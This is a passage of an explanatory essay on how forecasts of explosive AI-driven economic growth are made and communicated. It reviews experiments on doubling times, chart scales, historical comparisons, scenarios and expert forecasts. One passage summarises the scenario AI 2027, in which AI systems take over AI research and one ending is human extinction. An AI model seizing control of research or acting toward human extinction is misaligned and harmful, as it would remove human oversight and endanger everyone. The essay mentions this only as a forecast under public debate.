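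In Europe, the main concern was competition. EU leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI in Dublin on 13 November. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen described plans for seven large computing centres costing about €30 billion and said Europe needed at least €500 billion for technological independence, Xinhua reported in *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026). Europe would have reason to want its own computing centres even if AI were an ordinary technology.

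Legislators who address AI's economic effects mostly start with jobs. A bill by Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley would make companies report layoffs caused by AI. When The Center Square interviewed Elmendorf in July, the bill had been stuck in committee since November 2025. Elmendorf doubted that anyone could reliably tell these layoffs from others, and preferred to expand training for everyone who loses a job.

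### What plans and speeches can hide

CBO (2026) forecasts 1.8% growth, aiming for the middle of the range of likely outcomes under current law. Like a single best guess in a survey, that figure would hardly change if the forecasters privately gave a growth explosion a small chance. The forecast therefore doesn't show that they have never thought about 30% growth.

Forecasters also have reasons to be cautious in public. Congress uses CBO's figures to decide what it can afford, so a mistaken forecast of explosive growth could justify heavy borrowing. Richey's mockery of the Dallas chart shows that an economist at a central bank can attract ridicule just for plotting such growth.

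Optimistic forecasts may not reveal what policymakers expect from AI either. With growth of 3%, higher tariffs and lower interest rates, the Trump administration can project that the deficit will halve over ten years instead of doubling. A government therefore has a motive to forecast high growth whatever its economists believe about AI.

Politicians' statements are also weak evidence of what they understand. A senator may say nothing about AGI because they are uninformed, unconvinced or busy with other matters, while one who talks about it constantly may be repeating a briefing. Politicians may also say little about growth because voters are more likely to ask about jobs or electricity bills than about the growth rate in 2040.

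Confidential surveys avoid some of these pressures and can reveal expectations that don't appear in official plans. Four fifths of the national security practitioners expected AGI by 2035, before the end of the ten-year period for which CBO projects growth of 1.8%. The two forecasts come from different people and are compatible, since many economists expect modest growth even with extremely capable AI.

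Institutions may also study possibilities that they leave out of their main forecasts. The contents list of the IMF's October *World Economic Outlook* (2026) includes a scenario about commodity and bond markets, but none about faster growth from AI. Yet IMF staff had already held a scenario-planning exercise on AI. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi et al., 2026) describes the exercise in a note with the usual disclaimer that its views are not necessarily the IMF's.

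## Which ways of presenting the forecast help people understand it

A growth explosion can be presented as a percentage, a doubling time, a chart, a historical comparison or a story. Researchers have tested several of these choices, mostly during the Covid-19 epidemic and with infections instead of economic output. The simplest and best-tested advice is to state a doubling time instead of a percentage.

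### Doubling times

*How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (Schonger and Sele, 2020) reports an experiment with 459 students at Swiss universities, none of them in scientific or technical fields. It took place in March 2020, while Swiss schools and most shops were closed. The students read about a country with 974 cases of a disease. If the country did nothing, cases would grow by 26% a day and reach about 1 million in 30 days. Measures such as social distancing would cut growth to 9% a day, resulting in about 13,000 cases. The students had to answer by intuition, without a calculator.

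Half of the students read these growth rates, while the other half read that cases doubled every 3 days, or every 8 days with the measures. Within each half, some students estimated the number of cases after 30 days and others how long the country would take to reach 1 million cases. The table gives the median answers and, in brackets, the share of students who underestimated the growth or the benefit of slowing it.

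| Question | Correct answer | Students given growth rates | Students given doubling times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases after 30 days without measures | about 1 million | 15,000 (90%) | 256,000 (67%) |
| Cases after 30 days with measures | about 13,000 | 5,000 (65%) | 15,000 (41%) |
| Cases avoided by the measures | about 985,000 | 8,600 (94%) | 82,000 (87%) |
| Days to 1 million without measures | 30 | 30 (42%) | 30 (21%) |
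| Days to 1 million with measures | 80 | 90 (54%) | 80 (28%) |
| Days gained by the measures | 50 | 60 (44%) | 50 (36%) |

Without measures, cases double ten times in 30 days. An answer of 15,000 corresponds to about four of those doublings, and 256,000 to about eight. Doubling times help because people can count doublings instead of calculating compound growth. But the median student still missed two doublings, so the answer was only a quarter of the correct number.

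Students did best when they estimated times, partly because that question is easier to get nearly right. Someone who leaves out two doublings will be off by about 750,000 when estimating cases, but by only six days when estimating time. "A month" is also a natural guess, and here it happened to be right.

The hardest question was how many cases the measures would avoid. Most students who answered it first gave a number smaller than the difference between their own later estimates with and without the measures. People who hear that growth might be 30% instead of 3% have to make the same kind of comparison, so it is safer to state what each rate would lead to. A warning about exponential growth bias probably won't be enough. Of the students who estimated cases from growth rates, 83% believed that others would answer too low, but 90% answered too low themselves.

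At 3% growth, an economy doubles about every 23 years, compared with every 2.6 years at 30%. Output takes 78 years to grow tenfold at 3% and less than nine at 30%. A baby born at the start would be in old age when that happened at 3% growth, but still at primary school at 30%.

Doubling times can mislead too. "The economy doubles every 2.6 years" sounds as if the growth will continue indefinitely, but a growth explosion could be short. A forecaster who expects the boom to last ten years should say so and state how large the economy would be by the end.

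*Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures* recommends adding a short series of predicted numbers each time the word "exponential" is used, because repeating the word alone hardly helps. For an economy that starts at 100, the sizes after 5, 10, 15 and 20 years would be 116, 134, 156 and 181 at 3% growth. At 30% they would be 371, 1,379, 5,119 and 19,005. The series should run to the date that matters, so that readers don't have to continue it themselves.

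### Linear and logarithmic charts

A chart can show the whole path, but people read it differently depending on the vertical scale. On a linear scale, equal distances represent equal amounts, and growth at a constant percentage rate curves upwards. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal multiples, so the step from 10 to 100 is as tall as the step from 100 to 1,000, and the same growth is a straight line.

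For *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences* (2020), Romano, Sotis and colleagues showed about 2,000 Americans a chart of US Covid-19 deaths in April 2020, on either a linear or a logarithmic scale. They asked in which of two successive six-day periods deaths had increased more. The published regression implies that about 84% of the linear group answered correctly, compared with 41% of the logarithmic group. When the chart showed an invented infection, the figures were 92% and 10%. Many people apparently took a flattening logarithmic line to mean that fewer people were dying. The logarithmic group also predicted the death toll a week later less accurately, and tended to guess too high.

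*Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* used a different task and found that logarithmic charts made people's estimates much more accurate overall. Its 122 participants first received an explanation of logarithmic scales, then looked at the first 20 days of imaginary epidemics and estimated the number of cases on day 30. With logarithmic charts, their estimates were about right for an epidemic that grew by an average of 31% a day. They did worst with linear charts whose vertical axis ran up to 10,000 cases, on which the early growth looked almost flat.

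These results are compatible. Someone who knows how to read a logarithmic chart can extend a straight line, which is easier than extending a steep curve. But judging how much was added in a given period means converting distances on the chart back into amounts, and many people don't do that.

Linear and logarithmic scales would both distort a growth explosion. A chart might compare two economies that start at the same size and grow for 25 years, one at 2.5% a year and the other at 30%. On a linear scale, the faster economy's first ten years would take up only about 2% of the chart's height, even though it would become 14 times as large. A reader might conclude that little happens for a decade. On a logarithmic scale, the faster economy's line would rise only about ten times as far as the slower one's, although that economy would end up about 380 times as large as the other. A linear chart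 of the first ten years, with the sizes after 25 years written beside the lines, would avoid most of both problems.

A clearer chart may not change what people want governments to do. In the study by Romano and colleagues, people shown the linear chart wanted businesses to stay closed for longer but were less supportive of closing them. Both differences were significant only after adjustment for people's other answers. In Canada, *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support* found that the choice of scale had no effect on support for confinement.

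### A century in a decade

Historical comparisons describe fast growth in terms of events people already know. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years.

Their argument starts from the world's research effort. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. The number of AI systems that companies can run at a given level of ability has been growing about 25-fold a year, because the systems become about ten times as efficient and the available computing power grows about 2.5-fold. Suppose AI's research effort has just caught up with humanity's, so that each contributes one unit. If these trends continued for another year, people would contribute 1.04 units and AI would contribute 25, so total effort would have grown 13-fold.

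As a rough check, suppose that technological progress depends on how fast research effort grows. Effort now grows by 4% a year, or about 48% over ten years (1.04^10 = 1.48), so making ten years' progress in one would require it to grow by about 48% in a year. A 13-fold increase is far more than that, so the trends could slow a great deal without ruling out a century of progress in a decade.

The bigger uncertainties are whether AI will match human researchers at all, and how much of research is thinking rather than running experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect mathematics and computer science to speed up more than drug development or particle physics, which need slow or expensive experiments.

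To show what a century of change in one decade might be like, one thought experiment squeezes the events of 1925 to 2025 into the ten years after 1925. Something that happened 40 years after 1925 now happens after four. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific takes place in late 1925 and the first moon landing in mid-1929. Scientists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Second World War lasts about seven months. Thirty former colonies become independent and write constitutions within one year.

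People would not think any faster, though. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, they would have taken a much riskier course. You could also picture a century of change at normal speed, with everyone awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

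The historical comparison fits the arithmetic of a growth explosion well, since ten years of growth at 30% would increase output as much as about 106 years at 2.5%. It also describes the change using time, which Schonger and Sele's students handled better than quantities. That is a reason to expect the comparison to help people understand the forecast, but their experiment did not test historical comparisons.

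Its main weakness is that technological progress is different from growth in output. Output could explode without new inventions if machines built more machines, and a century of discoveries could arrive well before businesses put them to use. A reader who pictures moon landings and atomic bombs will get a good sense of how little time people would have to react, but not necessarily of how much more the economy would produce.

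### Scenarios and stories

Some forecasters write their forecasts as stories with dates. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. In it, AI systems take over AI research during 2027, and one of the two endings is human extinction. Vice President JD Vance said the following month that he had read it.

Critics questioned the calculations behind the dates in AI 2027. A blogger called titotal argued that one of the models would predict much the same date even if today's AI were far less capable. The title also caused trouble. The authors considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median dates were later. By the end of 2025 Kokotajlo's had moved to around 2030, which some critics treated as an admission that the forecast had failed. A date makes a scenario memorable and easy to check, but it also encourages people to reject the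 whole idea when the date slips, even though a later growth explosion would be just as large.

Each event a writer adds to a scenario makes it easier to picture but less likely to come true exactly as told. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has a 90% chance of following from those before it, the chance that all ten happen is only 35%. Yet people often judge a more detailed story to be more likely. In the early 1980s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then break down. The second group gave the higher probability, although an invasion followed by a break in relations can't be more likely than a break alone.

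Stories can make a risk feel more personal. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, built an AI system that helps people write a story about their own lives in a possible future. In one experiment with 1,007 Americans, some wrote about waiting 14 months for a specialist because of cuts to science funding, others read an expert's story about the benefits of research, and the rest used the system to write about something unrelated. A second experiment, with 894 people, was about a cyberattack on satellites.

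The table shows how much more the personal stories affected people than the alternatives did, in standard deviations.

| | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|
| Risk feels closer, compared with an expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Risk feels closer, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Support for policy, compared with an expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Support for policy, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

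The risk felt closer in both experiments, but support for policies rose substantially only for satellites. In the science experiment, people who knew little about the subject changed most. A growth explosion is unfamiliar to nearly everyone, so personal stories might affect people strongly there too. However, people can feel close to an event without understanding its size or likelihood, and a well-written story could make a remote possibility feel closer than it should.

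Texts about AI itself have had mixed effects. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 people three articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards these readers had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing, but their views on whether AI would replace human workers hardly changed. In the main part of the experiment, 718 other people read neutral articles that described AI either in human terms, such as "how they think", or in mechanical ones. The wording made little or no difference to their opinions. An article's content seems to matter more than whether it describes AI in human terms, at least after one sitting.

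Experts may be harder to persuade. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI researchers and engineers, who each read one of four texts. One was from *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of the near future, and another was an ordinary news article about AI. None of the texts changed the experts' beliefs significantly. The best received was Stuart Russell's summary of the risks, while one participant complained about "the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per text, so the survey could easily have missed a modest effect.

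Discussion in person may do more, especially for newcomers. Among 89 people who attended an event at Harvard, the average estimate of the risk AI poses to humanity's survival rose by 6 percentage points, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Most did not change their estimate, but 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. The 15 people who had known only a little about the subject raised theirs by 12 points on average. The study had no comparison group, so it can't rule out that some attendees gave the answer the event seemed to call for.

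### Telling people what experts expect

The most direct approach is to tell people what experts predict. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tried this in March 2024 with 2,440 American adults. Three groups read that experts expected AI to replace workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060. A fourth group received no date.

UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that forecasts with nearer dates did not increase people's concern about job losses or their support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. When the researchers combined the three groups that read forecasts, they found that reading any forecast made people more concerned about unemployment caused by technology but did not change the policies they wanted.

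UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) found that only the most distant forecast date, 2060, significantly increased worry about losing a job. The researchers suggest that people may have found it more believable. If so, an urgent forecast can backfire when it is much more extreme than the audience will accept. The experiment did not measure credibility, though, and people reading the 2026 forecast today, after two more years of progress, might react differently.

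Communicators can also strongly influence their audience by choosing which forecast to present. Experts' answers vary considerably with the wording of the question, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out. In the AI Impacts survey, for instance, two ways of asking about full automation gave dates almost 70 years apart, and a communicator could honestly quote either date as what experts expect.

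Numbers about the size of the change have had small effects too. In spring 2024, for *Expecting job replacement by GenAI* (2025), Aoki, Park and colleagues told some workers in Japan and the United States that, according to a well-known study, generative AI could replace 14% of current jobs, and told others 47%. The figures differed by 33 points, but their regression implies that workers who read the higher one raised their estimate of job replacement within ten years by only about 4 points more in Japan and 2 points more in the United States. The estimate did not change for 59% of the Japanese workers and 46% of the Americans.

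The workers' caution was reasonable, because they did not learn who had made the estimate or what period it covered. In addition, the original research was about jobs exposed to automation, which AI would not necessarily replace.

In Japan, workers who came to expect more job replacement after receiving the new information also expected higher inflation and were more willing to use AI at work. In the United States, workers whose expectations shifted in the same way expected weaker short-term demand for their own jobs but were no more willing to use AI.

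Aoki and colleagues also asked the workers how fast they expected the economy to grow, but the highest option was "more than 5.0%". A worker who expected 6% growth and a worker who expected 30% would both have had to choose it. A better test would describe 30% growth to some people as a percentage, to others as a doubling time and to others as a century of growth in a decade. Everyone would then estimate how large the economy would be after ten years and, separately, how likely such growth was.
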